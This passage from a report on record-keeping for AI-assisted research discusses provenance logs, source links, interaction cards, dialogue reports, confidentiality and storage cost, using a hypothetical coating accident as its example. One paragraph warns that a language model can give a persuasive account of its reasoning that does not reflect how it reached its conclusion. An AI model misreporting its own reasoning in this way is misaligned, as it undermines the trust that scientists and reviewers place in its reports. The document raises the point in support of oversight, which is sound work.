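Someone investigating the ladder accident would want to know what the chemist asked, which version of the system produced the answer, what was in the cited paper, who decided to skip the test and what the contractor applied. Without records of these details, each party could blame another.

King lists what laboratories should keep: the model's identity and version, the date, important prompts, retrieved papers, programs, outputs, human changes, rejected alternatives and human checks. The amount should depend on how much the AI contributed, and spelling corrections need no record. Physical work needs two entries for each step, one for the command and one for what happened, because a robot told to dispense 100 microlitres may dispense less if its nozzle is blocked.

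Google Cloud's log for Co-Scientist might not include the chemist's question, so the laboratory would have to save its own copies of the research goal and the full report.

Links from claims to sources are probably the most useful record for preventing errors, because a reader can use them before any harm occurs. Opening the link would have shown the chemist that the polymer paper covered only dry air. But a link proves only that the source exists, so somebody still has to open it. An AI system's explanation of its own reasoning is weaker evidence. King warns that a language model can write a persuasive account that does not reflect how it reached its conclusion. A log of which files the model opened is harder to misread than such an account.

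Tomašev and colleagues also propose recording which findings depend on which, so that if a result failed, everyone who had built on it could receive an automatic warning. They suggest holding back part of the income from a discovery until an independent laboratory has reproduced it, so that whoever announced a false result would lose that income.

#### Cards and reports for readers

Full logs can be far too long for most readers. The Google DeepMind team behind the mathematics agent Aletheia has proposed "Human-AI Interaction Cards", which set out the important exchanges between the people and the system so that readers could judge how much the people had steered the result. In mathematics, the exchanges may contain nearly the whole discovery, but in biology, chemistry or materials science, a card would also need to cover the experiment, including any test that the laboratory left out.

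An earlier format, *AI Usage Cards* (2023), is a questionnaire with sections on project details, ideas and literature review, methods and experiments, writing, code and data, and ethics. It is quick to fill in but depends on the scientist's memory and honesty.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) presents a method that relies less on memory. Software turns the saved conversation into a short report with numbered exchanges and exact quotations from the human. The report marks each point where the research changed direction, lists the human and AI contributions side by side, and describes what the AI could have done better. In the coating case, the decision to skip the damp test would count as a change of direction, but the report would include it only if the chemist had discussed it with the system.

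*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) suggests that journals may come to require complete records of an agent's reasoning, code and tool use. Such records would help a specialist who suspects an error, but few reviewers have time to read them.

#### Confidentiality and cost

Complete records can expose patients' data, unpublished ideas and trade secrets. In dual-use research, they might also contain details that nobody should publish. The dialogue-report method lets the scientist choose a privacy level, including whether to show ideas from a brainstorming session. This is considerate to colleagues, but it also lets a scientist under suspicion decide what to leave out.

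Disclosing the use of AI can also harm careers. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) warns that if mathematicians value a theorem less because AI helped prove it, honest researchers will lose credit while those who hide their use of AI keep it. Early-career researchers have the most to lose. The same could happen in chemistry, so employers and prize committees would have to stop penalising disclosure before they could expect much of it.

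A good compromise is to publish a short card and keep the full log private at the institution, where an inquiry or a court could demand it. To show that nobody has altered the log, the institution could deposit a cryptographic hash of it with an outside body. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. The outside body would learn nothing about the log's contents. The hash cannot show that the log was complete, so software should record the work automatically as it happens.

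Storing text is cheap compared with running a laboratory. Organising and reading the records is the larger burden, because it takes people's time and adds to the work of verification. Laboratories can limit that work by reading closely only when something goes wrong or the stakes are high. They should keep the files for longer than the three years after the final financial report that US federal grant rules generally require, because misconduct inquiries can usually reach back six years and a product such as a ladder may stay in use for twenty.
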